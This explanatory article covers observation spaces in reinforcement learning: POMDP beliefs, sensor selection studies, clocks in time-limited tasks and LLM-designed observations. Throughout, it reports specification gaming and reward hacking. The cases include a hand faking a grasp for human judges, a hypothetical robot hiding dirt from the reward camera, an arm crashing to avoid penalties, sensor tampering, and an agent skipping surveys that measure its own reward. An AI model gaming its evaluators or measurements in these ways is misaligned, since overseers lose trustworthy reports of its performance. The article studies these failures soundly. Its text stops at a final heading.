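# Observation spaces in reinforcement learning: how they are specified and how errors in them enable specification gaming

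## What an observation space is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment, such as a video game, a simulated spacecraft, a kitchen, or a folder of source code. The environment's state is everything about it that affects what happens next and how good the outcome is. At each step, the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

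The agent usually acts on observations rather than on the state itself. An observation is what the agent's sensors or tools deliver at one step, such as a camera image, a list of joint angles or the output of a command. The observation space is the set of all observations the agent can receive, and the designer fixes it before training by choosing the sensors, variables or tools. The reward often comes from a program or a person that also has only a partial view of the environment. The designer's choices affect how well the agent learns and whether it learns the intended task or an easier substitute.

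### States, observations and beliefs

The simplest mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), has no observations because the agent reads the state directly. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds a set Ω of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′. The agent still tries to maximise its expected discounted reward, but it receives only o.

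A designer's choice of sensors is represented in the model by the observation set Ω and the observation function O. If the designer turns a robot's forward-facing camera to face backward, the states, transitions and rewards stay the same, but the observation function changes, and so does the set of policies the robot can carry out.

Kaelbling and colleagues had in mind a robot that finds its way around a large office building where many corridors look the same. If its policy maps only the latest observation to an action, the robot does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image containing a door, which could come from many locations that each need a different action. This problem, in which two states that call for different actions produce the same observation, is called state aliasing. Choosing at random among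 several actions helps a little, since a fixed rule can trap the robot in a loop, but giving the robot memory helps more.

In principle the agent should remember everything. As *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the standard result, the best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions or, equivalently, on the belief, which is the probability of each state given that history. The belief, in this technical sense, is only a list of probabilities, one for each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

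b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the agent. The factor O then raises the probabilities of states that fit the new observation and lowers the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues worked this through for a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. The other three cells look identical. The agent can go east or west. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4, so the belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It goes east and does not observe the goal. If it had started in cell 2, it would most likely have reached the goal, so that starting point loses most of its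 weight and the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). It goes east again and still does not observe the goal. The belief is now (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is probably in cell 4 and should turn round. The two observations were the same, so a policy based only on the latest one could not have distinguished the first step from the second.

A belief also explains why an agent would take an action mainly to gain information, such as reading a sign on the wall. The POMDP needs no separate category for such actions, since any action can change both the state and what the agent learns about it. However, Murphy describes exact solutions as computationally intractable and lists the usual substitutes. Frame stacking gives the policy the last few observations together, which is enough to judge the speed of a ball but leaves out anything older. A recurrent network carries a learned summary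 of the past from step to step, so it can retain information from much earlier, but without an explicit measure of uncertainty it will not usually plan to gather information.

### Who fixes the observation space

Someone has to specify the observation space. Gymnasium's *Spaces*, a documentation page for a widely used programming library for reinforcement-learning environments, says that every environment must have an attribute named `observation_space`. The page's example declares in one line of code that observations are pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent in that environment will never receive anything else. Another page, Gymnasium's *Create a Custom Environment*, tells authors to ask before writing code what information the agent needs and whether it should observe the environment fully or in part. A benchmark's author makes these choices for the benchmark. For a robot, the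 people who mount the sensors and choose which readings to pass on make them. For a language model that works on a computer through tools, whoever writes the tools and sets their permissions decides what the model can observe. For example, a command that prints files makes the text of every readable file a possible observation.

Designers have little theory to guide their choice of observations. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) reviewed the work on designing environments, called the topic underexplored, and found one algorithm for choosing observations automatically, by Kim and Ha. Designers more often use trial and error. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trains an agent to explore the behaviour of an unknown physical system. It had no standard set of observations to start from, so it compared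 the returns that several candidates reached in training and chose one on that basis.

Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, describe how such a set grows. Their agent steers a small spacecraft around a larger one to inspect 99 points on its surface. A point counts only when it is in view and lit by the Sun. Position and velocity alone had seemed to give little improvement in training, so the developers kept adding sensors and never removed any. One gave the number of points inspected so far, another the angle of the Sun, and a third the direction towards the nearest cluster of uninspected points. They decided against the alternative of a separate input for each point, marking whether the agent had inspected it, because this would make the network much larger and would not carry over to a spacecraft that needed more points.

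A hand-written world model fixes variables in the same way. A world model is the set of variables and rules an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model, with every state listed in advance. The agent's belief assigns probabilities only to those states. If the modeller had left out a side door in the corridor, no sequence of observations could raise the probability of standing behind it, because the model would have no state for that position. The agent would be unaware of the door, rather than unsure whether it is open. More sensors would not help unless somebody also added the missing states to the list.

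### Three observers

In practice, a reinforcement learning environment can have up to three observers, each with its own observation function: the agent (O_A), the program that computes the reward (O_R) and, in some set-ups, a human evaluator (O_H). The textbook POMDP includes only the agent's observation function. Its reward function R(s, a) takes the true state as input, which in effect assumes that the full state is available when the reward is computed.

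In the spacecraft task, the reward program has more information than the agent. It adds 0.1 to the reward for every newly inspected point, so it must keep track of all 99 points, while the agent receives at most eleven numbers. This gap is common in simulators, where the reward program can read the simulator's internal variables, but less common elsewhere. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a system for the video game Minecraft in which a learned model scores how well the last few frames of video match a written goal, such as shearing a sheep for wool. Neither the model nor the agent has access to the game's underlying state, so the reward depends on the video.

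Human evaluators also usually watch a video. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same episode as a trick on the reward model, the program that learns to predict the human judgements. Both descriptions are right, because the reward model learned from people who had only the camera's view.

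Information from one of the three views can reach another. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out that research on learning in POMDPs tacitly treats the reward as one of the agent's observations. An agent that observes its reward gets some of the information that the reward program receives. In the spacecraft task, for example, an agent that remembered its rewards could estimate how many points it had inspected without a sensor that counts them.

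If two states produce the same observation under O_R, any reward formula that depends only on that observation gives them the same reward. Rewarding them differently requires changing O_R.

### Four kinds of error

An observation space can go wrong when it contains too little or too much information, when the agent can change what an observer receives, or when observations in deployment differ from those in training.

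Hamilton and colleagues tested the first two on the spacecraft task. They trained ten agents with each of the eight combinations of the three sensors, starting each agent from a different random point, and changed nothing else. In the table, success means the agent inspected all 99 points, and fuel use is the total change in velocity. The figures are averages over the middle half of the results.

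| Sensors added to position and velocity | Success rate | Fuel use (m/s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 13.62 | 8.00 |
| Count | 0.04 | 56.29 | 3.26 |
| Sun angle | 0.16 | 8.20 | 7.55 |
| Direction to uninspected points | 0.58 | 9.46 | 8.21 |
| Count and Sun angle | 0.00 | 52.80 | 3.22 |
| Count and direction | 0.28 | 4.78 | 8.70 |
| Sun angle and direction | 0.71 | 3.23 | 9.32 |
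| All three | 0.48 | 5.18 | 8.98 |

Agents without any extra sensor completed the inspection more often than all the others, but they used about four times as much fuel as agents with the Sun angle and the direction sensor. The reward favours the latter because missing one point lowers it by only 0.1, the same as 1 m/s of velocity change. A policy that saves 10 m/s and occasionally misses the last point therefore earns more reward.

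The count sensor is the clearest case of an observation space that includes too much. Adding it lowered the success rate in all four of the comparisons that the table allows, and lowered the total reward in three. The count is accurate, but the extra input seems to have made a good policy harder to find in a limited amount of training. In theory it cannot reduce the best achievable return, because a policy can always ignore an input. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated aircraft similarly navigated a tunnel less well when it received its own internal state as well as its distances from the walls, although this was a quick demonstration that the paper does not claim is complete. An observation can also be too large. A full record of the regions already explored would have been useful to the agent in the *Space-Filling Input Design* work,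 but such a record grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the agent received a compressed version.

A second way to have too much information is an information leak, an observation that gives the agent something the task was meant to withhold, such as the answer. Better learning does not fix this, because a more capable learner will use the leak more reliably.

An agent changes its observations whenever it moves its camera, and this is usually harmless. The error arises when a designer treats an observation as evidence about the state, but the agent can change the observation without changing the state. Krakovna and colleagues identify a common assumption behind this error, that the agent's actions cannot affect its task specification. The assumption may hold in a sealed simulator, but it fails in the physical world, where the reward function is stored on a computer, the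 preferences are in a person's head, and an agent could affect either. Skalse and colleagues count sensor tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

The last error requires no action by the agent. A policy maps observations to actions, so behaviour can change if the observation function changes between training and use, even when the task stays the same. For example, a robot trained on clean computer-generated images may encounter glare and a dirty lens in use. The 99 separate inputs that Hamilton and colleagues rejected would have had a related defect, because they would have worked only for spacecraft with the same number of points as the training spacecraft.

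The consequences depend on whether the agent or the reward program has the faulty view. An agent that lacks information it needs tends to do badly, and its low reward usually reveals the problem. When the reward program lacks information, the agent can collect a high reward despite a poor outcome, and the training figures will look excellent.

### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many authors call it reward hacking. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and they define "specification"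 broadly to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. They also warn that a stronger learning algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

The Lego reward used an accurate measurement of the right block but applied a bad formula to it. A designer could fix the formula by adding conditions, such as requiring the top face to be above the bottom face. This kind of fix doesn't work when the observations lack the information the reward needs.

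Skalse and colleagues give a precise test that compares the proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant. Because the test is so strict, its result is little guide to how much damage to expect in a given case. That depends on which policies training is likely to reach and how much harm those policies would do.

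In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot works in a room with a rug and dirt on the floor. A ceiling camera sends pictures to the reward program, which gives 10 points if the final picture shows no dirt. The robot also receives a penalty for the time and energy it uses, which is 4 points for cleaning the floor and 1 point for sweeping the dirt under the rug. The owner wants the dirt gone, so the true reward is 10 points if there is no dirt anywhere in the room and 0 otherwise, minus the same penalties.

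| Action | Cost | Camera picture | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Dirt | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 4 | No dirt | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Hide the dirt | 1 | No dirt | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Hiding the dirt scores higher than cleaning it up under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. A robot that learns to maximise the proxy will hide the dirt, which is worse for the owner than leaving the robot switched off.

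Suppose the owner fits the robot with a better onboard camera that can detect dirt through the rug. The proxy returns in the table stay the same, because they depend on the ceiling camera and the costs, neither of which involves the robot's own observations. Losing track of the dirt was not what led the robot to sweep it under the rug, and the new camera could even help it check that the dirt is well covered.

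If the reward program gets a sensor under the rug and the robot stays the same, hidden dirt no longer earns the 10. The proxy return for hiding falls from 9 to −1, while cleaning still earns 6, so the proxy ranking now matches the true one. The sensor doesn't have to work every time. If it detects the dirt with probability p, hiding has an expected return of 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p, which is below 6 when p exceeds 0.3. A person who judged the room from the ceiling camera's picture would also miss dirt under the rug, and would need the same remedy.

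The remedy works only for the rug. If the room also has a cupboard that neither sensor reaches, and moving the dirt there incurs a penalty of 2, then doing so has a proxy return of 8 and a true return of −2. The robot again has an option with a higher proxy return than cleaning.

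## Choosing sensors for simulated walking robots

Researchers often train simulated walking robots from one of two public collections of tasks, OpenAI Gym (the forerunner of Gymnasium) and the DeepMind Control Suite. The collections share several robots, but their designers chose different observations for them. The Control Suite gives the one-legged Hopper contact flags, which are yes-or-no signals for whether a part of the body touches the ground, but Gym does not. For the two-legged Walker2D, Gym supplies the joint positions and the orientation of the torso, whereas the Control Suite supplies the orientation of each body part relative to the world.

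In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) attribute these differences to the lack of an established principle for choosing observations. They say roboticists usually start with all the raw sensor readings and add to the list by trial and error. Benchmarks seldom expose the problem because researchers must keep the observations fixed when using them to compare learning algorithms. Kim and Ha instead varied the observations while using the same algorithm.

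### The benchmark

They used four Gym tasks: Hopper, Walker2D, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and a double pendulum that the agent balances on a moving cart. The actions, rewards and starting positions stayed the same. For each set of observations, they trained agents from ten random seeds with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Set | What the agent receives |
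|---|---|
| Raw sensors | Joint angles and speeds, tilt of the torso and its rate of change, acceleration of the torso |
| Generalised coordinates | Position and tilt of the torso, joint angles, and the speeds of all of these |
| Maximal coordinates | Position, velocity and rotation of every body part in space |
| Gym default | Height and tilt of the torso, joint angles, and all speeds |
| Raw sensors and contact flags | Raw sensors, plus a flag for each contact sensor on the feet |
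| Raw sensors and positions | Raw sensors, plus the position of every body part in space |
| Kim and Ha's own set | Raw sensors, plus the height and linear velocity of the torso |

All the observation sets worked reasonably well on the pendulum. On the three locomotion tasks, agents with only raw sensors learned worst on average, and adding the torso's height and velocity helped noticeably. A likely reason is that these tasks mainly reward forward speed, while the raw sensors measure acceleration. An agent could estimate its speed by adding up accelerations over time, but the policies in this benchmark had no memory. Kim and Ha also tried giving agents the last two observations and the action between them, which helped slightly, and helped the raw-sensor agents most.

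The choice between the two coordinate systems made no notable difference, and neither did the reference frame in the spacecraft-inspection task. Hamilton and colleagues trained 30 of their 110 agents to test whether it matters if positions are measured from the inspected spacecraft or from the agent. The average total reward stayed between 9.28 and 9.38 in all four versions. Converting one frame to the other takes only simple arithmetic, which a network learns quickly. Hamilton and colleagues expect a larger effect for a spacecraft that also has to control its rotation.

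Contact flags made almost no difference in the benchmark, apart from a small gain on HalfCheetah. This was surprising because engineers who write walking controllers by hand often depend on knowing when a foot is on the ground, and many legged robots carry sensors for this purpose.

Only one input, the robot's horizontal position, did clear harm. Kim and Ha had removed it from every set because the robot's place on flat ground has no bearing on how it should take the next step. When they put it back into their own set, performance on Hopper dropped sharply. Looking for other harmful inputs, they tried a clock, a frame counter, the previous action, a running total of foot contacts, and random numbers, but none had a noticeable effect. They suspect that an irrelevant input is harmful only if it dominates early learning and then proves useless over a longer horizon.

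The count of inspected points in the spacecraft task fits this description fairly well. Hamilton and colleagues report that all their sensors, including the count, generally sped up learning during the first million steps of training, but by two million steps the count was preventing further improvement in some of the combinations. Training lasted five million steps, so a designer who had stopped early might have judged the count useful.

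### The search algorithm

The benchmark suggested that the value of a channel, meaning a single input or a closely related set of inputs, depends on which other channels the agent has. Testing channels one at a time would therefore not be enough. Kim and Ha wrote a search algorithm that works as follows:

1. Train an agent on the raw sensors and record its score, which is the average reward per episode over the whole training run.
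2. Choose a group of related channels at random and add it to the best set so far. The groups were the torso's position, the torso's velocity, the positions of all body parts, the contact flags and the previous action.
3. Train a new agent on the enlarged set for 200,000 steps, or 30,000 for the pendulum.
4. If the new score is no better than the best so far, discard the group. If it is better, keep the group and run a test that removes unnecessary channels.
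5. Repeat from step 2 until the set stops improving.

The dropout-permutation test in step 4 trains another agent with dropout, which randomly blanks out some inputs during training so that the policy does not depend too heavily on any one of them. The test then replaces one channel at a time with random values from that channel's normal range and measures the score again. A large drop in the score means the policy was using the channel. If the score stays the same or rises, the test removes the channel.

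The test's result depends heavily on the dropout rate, as a trial on Hopper showed. Kim and Ha included the harmful horizontal position among the inputs. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the policy scored 1,051. Randomising the horizontal position raised the score to 1,451, so the test correctly identified it as harmful. Randomising the forward velocity lowered the score to 529. With a dropout rate of 0.01, the policy scored 2,685, but randomising the horizontal position lowered this to 983. The test would have kept the harmful channel because the policy had come to rely on it. The test measures how much one trained policy uses a channel, which can differ from how well a new policy would do without it.

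The simulated robots learned at least as fast with the sets the search found as with either the raw sensors or Gym's default set, except on HalfCheetah, where the search missed the best set. Kim and Ha think HalfCheetah has less trouble with balance and so does better with few inputs, while their search tends to keep redundant ones. They ran the search ten times on each task, and the table shows how many runs kept each group.

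| Group | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso velocity | 9 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Previous action | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Body-part positions | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Torso position | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Contact flags | 0 | 3 | 2 | none available |

The result for torso velocity is convincing, and the low numbers for contact flags agree with the benchmark. The other results are harder to interpret. Six runs on Hopper kept the previous action, which made no noticeable difference when Kim and Ha added it to their set by hand. Whether a group stays depends on a single training run, so some of these selections are probably due to chance. Only one run on Hopper kept the torso's position, even though height was one of the two useful additions in the benchmark. The positions of the body parts also indicate height, which may partly explain why.

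Most of the compute goes to training, since each proposed group needs a new agent and each accepted group needs another for the removal test. Shorter runs would take less compute, but when Kim and Ha cut them below 100,000 steps, the resulting sets were much worse. Even 200,000 steps may be too few to expose an input like the spacecraft's count sensor, which helps at first and does harm later.

### The score decides which sensors stay

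Suppose this kind of search, without the removal test, were run on the spacecraft task, using the average total rewards measured by Hamilton and colleagues as its scores. It would start at 8.00 with no extra sensors. Adding only the count would give 3.26 and adding only the Sun angle 7.55, so it would reject both. Adding the direction to uninspected points would give 8.21, so it would keep that sensor. The outcome then depends on which sensor it tries next. If it tried the Sun angle, the score would rise to 9.32, and it would then reject the count, which would lower the score to 8.98. If it tried the count first, the score would rise to 8.70, and adding the Sun angle would raise it to 8.98. The search would then finish with all three sensors, even though removing the count would raise the score to 9.32.

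Scoring by success rate would change the result. Each sensor on its own lowers that rate, so the search would keep its starting set of sensors. The designer has to decide whether that is the right answer, based on how much fuel the last point of success rate is worth.

A search of this kind cannot distinguish a real improvement from specification gaming. Suppose the cleaning robot whose reward depends on a ceiling camera cannot yet locate the rug. Its best option is to clean the floor, which gives a proxy return of 6. If the search adds a sensor that locates the rug, the robot can learn to hide the dirt instead, which gives a proxy return of 9. The search keeps the sensor because the proxy return rose, even though the true return fell from 6 to −1.

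One protection is to score the candidates on something other than the training reward. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* did this for agents that learn to set the controls of a power grid. Its search covered 15 design choices, including five switches that each added one kind of redundant measurement, such as the load on the power lines. Because the search could also change the reward formula, it could not use the reward to compare designs. Instead, it counted how often the agent's settings broke the grid's limits and compared the cost of its valid settings with the optimum. This took 300 training runs for each of five tasks. Across the tasks, designs that included line loads and voltages tended to do better, especially at staying within the limits, whereas earlier work by the same researchers had favoured leaving such measurements out.

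The designs this search produced partly depended on the learning algorithm. When the researchers moved them from the algorithm used in the search to soft actor-critic, one design kept the grid within its limits almost perfectly but had the worst costs of the four combinations tested. They compare this to overfitting. The experiment changed rewards, training data and observations together, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from the observations. It does suggest that sensors tuned for one algorithm need retesting when the algorithm changes.

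### Inputs that add no information

Giving an agent an input that it could calculate from its other inputs can greatly improve its performance. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach a target about a centimetre in size anywhere in their working space. The agent moved the arm by making small changes to its joint angles. The joint angles and the target's position are enough to determine what to do, but agents with only these inputs needed 150 to 200 million steps to reach the target in 80% of episodes, and they ended 2 to 4 cm away from it. A deeper network did not solve the problem. Adding the position of the arm's tip raised the success rate to 96% and cut the final distance to 0.5 cm. The tip's position follows from the joint angles by geometry, but learning that geometry takes a lot of training.

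Weihing and Eivazi then placed a spherical obstacle in the working space. Giving the agent the distance from each segment of the arm to the obstacle cut the collision rate from 8% to 4.5%. The reward program uses the same distances to penalise the arm for coming too close, so the new input gave the agent direct access to a quantity it was already being scored on. Adding the obstacle's size as an input did not help, probably because the size never changed during training. Size did matter in later tests with other obstacles. Agents trained with an obstacle of 2.5 cm radius hit one of 10 cm radius in 6.6% of episodes, compared with 4.1% for agents trained on the larger size.

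In the same study, Weihing and Eivazi encountered a small case of specification gaming when they penalised high acceleration to make the arm move more smoothly. With a large penalty, the agent learned to crash immediately, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties from accumulating. They then removed the penalty. If an automatic search had been choosing inputs by total reward with the large penalty in place, it would have favoured any input that helped the arm crash sooner.

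### Features written by language models

Language models are well suited to adding useful inputs, such as the position of an arm's tip, because these are easy to describe in words and easy to program. Wang, Qu and colleagues had a language model write code for additional task-related features in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They reported an average of 29% more accumulated reward than the best existing methods on simulated control tasks, and 30% higher success rates on robotics tasks.

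Two papers from 2025 extended the idea. In *Agent^2*, a language model receives the environment's source code and default observation space, along with instructions to design a new one. *LERO* applies the method to teams of agents. Its language model receives a description of what each agent observes locally, writes code to estimate the overall situation, and revises the code after seeing the training results.

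LIMEN, the system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026), uses a language model to write both the observations and the reward. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of the task and of the simulator's internal variables, and the model writes one function that turns those variables into observations and another that calculates the reward. LIMEN trains agents with both functions, measures how often the agents succeed, and sends the model the results, along with some of the best programs so far and recent failures. Each run tries 30 candidates, takes one to seven hours of computing depending on the task, and costs about $3 to $11 in language-model fees.

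Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three grid-world puzzles and two robotics tasks. In one robotics task, a four-legged robot has to keep its balance and position while the simulator pushes it sideways. In the other, a robot arm has to follow a moving target. They also ran versions in which the model could write only the observations or only the reward.

Success on the puzzles depended mostly on the observations. In the hardest puzzle, the agent had to complete a series of steps across several rooms. It succeeded 85% of the time when the model wrote both the observation and reward functions, but 1% of the time when the model wrote only the reward. The default observations showed the agent a small patch of the grid and left out the relations between objects that it needed to solve the puzzle. Success with the arm depended more on the reward. The arm succeeded 70% of the time when the model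 wrote only the reward, 45% when it wrote both functions, and never when it wrote only the observations. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the drop from 70% to 45% to overly complex observations. When nothing limited the number of features, the model tended to write too many, including 174 for a puzzle that only required picking up an object. The walking robot reached 48% when the model wrote both functions.

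Most of the improvement came from testing and revising the code. When Jaswal and colleagues asked for 30 independent attempts without feedback, the average success rate on the hardest puzzle was 0.8%, compared with 76% for the best candidate from the full process. The process is also unreliable on hard tasks. Two of five runs on that puzzle found good solutions, and the other three never got above 10%. A stronger language model might narrow both gaps.

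LIMEN judges each candidate by a measure of success separate from the reward. This gives some protection against a badly written reward, because if the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, the success rate stays low and the system discards the code. But nothing checks the measure itself, so if agents can satisfy it without doing the task, the search will favour observations and rewards that help them do so. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a reliable measure and on access to the simulator's internal variables, many of which a physical robot could not sense. Access to these variables also creates a risk of information leaks.

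All these methods choose or combine quantities that someone has already made available, so none can recover a variable missing from the simulator or the list of candidates.

### Agents that pay for measurements

Sensors cost money, take up space and use power, so a designer may want the smallest set that still allows good performance. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) formalises this choice. Given a complete model of the environment and a limit of B distinct observations, the task is to choose which observation each state produces and which action the agent takes in response, so that the result meets a chosen target. In the four-cell corridor with the goal in cell 3, two observations are enough. Cells 1 and 2 can share one because the agent should go east from both, and cell 4 needs a different one because the agent should go west. The method works only in environments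 where every state and transition has been modelled in advance.

Another option is to let the agent decide when to use a sensor. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls sensing active when the learning system controls which sensory information it acquires. In one form, active-measure reinforcement learning, each measurement carries a penalty. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill formalized this in 2021 with a model in which the agent can see the full state without error for a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) shows how to fit that model into a broader one by splitting every ordinary action into two, one with a measurement and one without, and including the penalty in the reward for the first.

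Charging an agent the same amount for every measurement is often unrealistic. *To Measure or Not* (2025) studies an agent that manages crops and chooses which features of the field to measure, each at its own cost. It criticises earlier work on a simulated medical task for charging the same amount to measure heart rate and blood glucose, which have very different costs in practice.

Measuring something can also change it. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, and whether to suggest a walk. The survey helps the agent decide whether to make the suggestion, but too many surveys make users less engaged, which makes later suggestions less effective.

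Gao and colleagues split the value of a measurement into an immediate effect and a delayed one. The immediate effect is the improvement in the next decision, which is never negative because the agent can ignore what it learns. The delayed effect is the measurement's effect on the future, which can be negative. Suppose a user is equally likely to be in either of two moods, and each calls for a different action. The right action is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. The agent can expect 5 points without a survey and gets 10 with one, so the survey is worth sending if it does less than 5 points of future harm. If the agent is already 90% sure of the mood, it can expect 9 points without asking, so the survey is worth at most 1.

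They tested a learning algorithm based on this model on 42 simulated users, built from real participants' data, and compared it with agents that always or never sent the survey. When surveys did no harm, always sending them worked best, with the selective agent close behind. When surveys did a small amount of harm and the benefit of a suggestion depended strongly enough on the user's commitment, the selective agent did significantly better than the others. If commitment made little difference to which action was best, the agent that never sent surveys did better than the selective agent, which had to learn when to send them.

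In HeartSteps, the user's commitment is also the reward, so by choosing when to survey the user, the agent controls part of the evidence about its own performance. On days without a survey, the algorithm estimates the reward from the agent's belief about the user. If the underlying model is correct, skipping surveys cannot raise this estimate on average, because the belief already accounts for every answer the user might give. If the model is too optimistic, a survey would tend to lower the estimate, so the estimated reward would be higher on days without one. The algorithm could then learn to avoid surveys even when asking would be better for the user.

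## Leaving the clock out of a time-limited task

Simulators usually stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one. Gym's walking robots, for example, run for at most 1,000 steps. The number of steps left affects how much reward the agent can still collect, so it is part of the state, but the standard observations leave it out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2018) points out that two moments differing only in the time left then look identical to the agent, a case of state aliasing.

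A hypothetical example shows how leaving out the clock can lower an agent's reward. The agent stands at a fork. A prize worth 1 is one step away, and a prize worth 5 is four steps away. Taking either prize ends the episode. The agent has two steps left on half of its visits to the fork and six on the other half.

| Policy | Two steps left | Six steps left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the small prize | 1 | 1 | 1 |
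| Always go for the large prize | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Check the clock, then choose | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Choosing at random does not help, because an agent that goes for the large prize with probability p earns 2.5p + (1 − p) on average, which is never more than 2.5. More training does not help either, because the two kinds of visit produce the same observation.

The cut-off seems random to an agent without a clock, and its apparent probability depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps, which would estimate a 1/T chance per step of the episode ending there. If it always left that position at once, it would estimate the chance as zero. The environment therefore seems to change whenever the agent's policy changes.

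### Giving the agent a clock

If the time limit is part of the task, the designer can add the remaining time to the observation. If the limit is fixed, the time elapsed since the start works equally well.

Pardo and colleagues first tested this on small problems. In one, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 on every later step. In a ten-step episode, jumping immediately gives a return of 1 − 9 = −8, and never jumping gives 0. An agent with a clock can wait for nine steps and jump on the last, for a return of 1.

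In another task, a car has to reach an exit nine places ahead in a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but has a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, since 0.8 is better than 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it is still in the queue, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once, and again if the first attempt leaves the car where it was, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The agents with a clock learned to adjust their risks in this way. Those without one settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each place in the queue, and the mixture varied with the random seed.

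Leaving out the clock can also do harm when the best policy does not depend on the time. Pardo and colleagues placed an agent at random on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move cost 1, staying still cost nothing, and an episode lasted three steps. The best policy, which depends only on the agent's position, is to walk to the nearest goal if it is within reach and otherwise to stay still. Without a clock, the agent learned to walk towards the nearest goal even from positions where it could not reach it in time.

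The error comes from bootstrapping, which means estimating the value of a position partly from the current estimate for the next position. (The value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.) On the last step of an episode nothing follows, so the algorithm uses the reward alone. An agent without a clock averages the two kinds of update. In this grid, two thirds of the moves had another step after them, so the estimate for a cell two moves from the larger goal came to

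2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × 49) + 1/3 × (−1) ≈ 31.3

Here 49 is the value of the cell next to the goal and 0.99 is the discount factor. Repeating the calculation gives about 19.7 for a cell three moves away and 12.0 for one four moves away. An agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so the correct value is 0, which it gets by staying still. The agent with a clock kept a separate estimate for each time step and learned the best policy. Algorithms that learn only from complete returns avoid this error, but without a clock they still cannot time the jump in the first problem.

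Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the observations of Gym's simulated robots, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On several robots, this clearly improved both the final score and the stability of training. Without the clock, Walker2D and a humanoid robot often learned equally well at first, but their progress later levelled off. A robot that falls over early never reaches the time limit. As it gets better at staying upright, more of its episodes run out of time, and without a clock it receives inconsistent returns for situations that look the same. The clock made a greater difference with a discount factor of 1, which gives distant rewards full weight. Under that setting, agents without a clock often got drastically worse during training.

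When given a clock and a limit of 300 steps, the Hopper robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. This is a good strategy if the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is specification gaming if the designer wants a robot that can keep hopping. The clock made this behavior possible by letting the robot time its leap.

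### Estimating value past the cut-off

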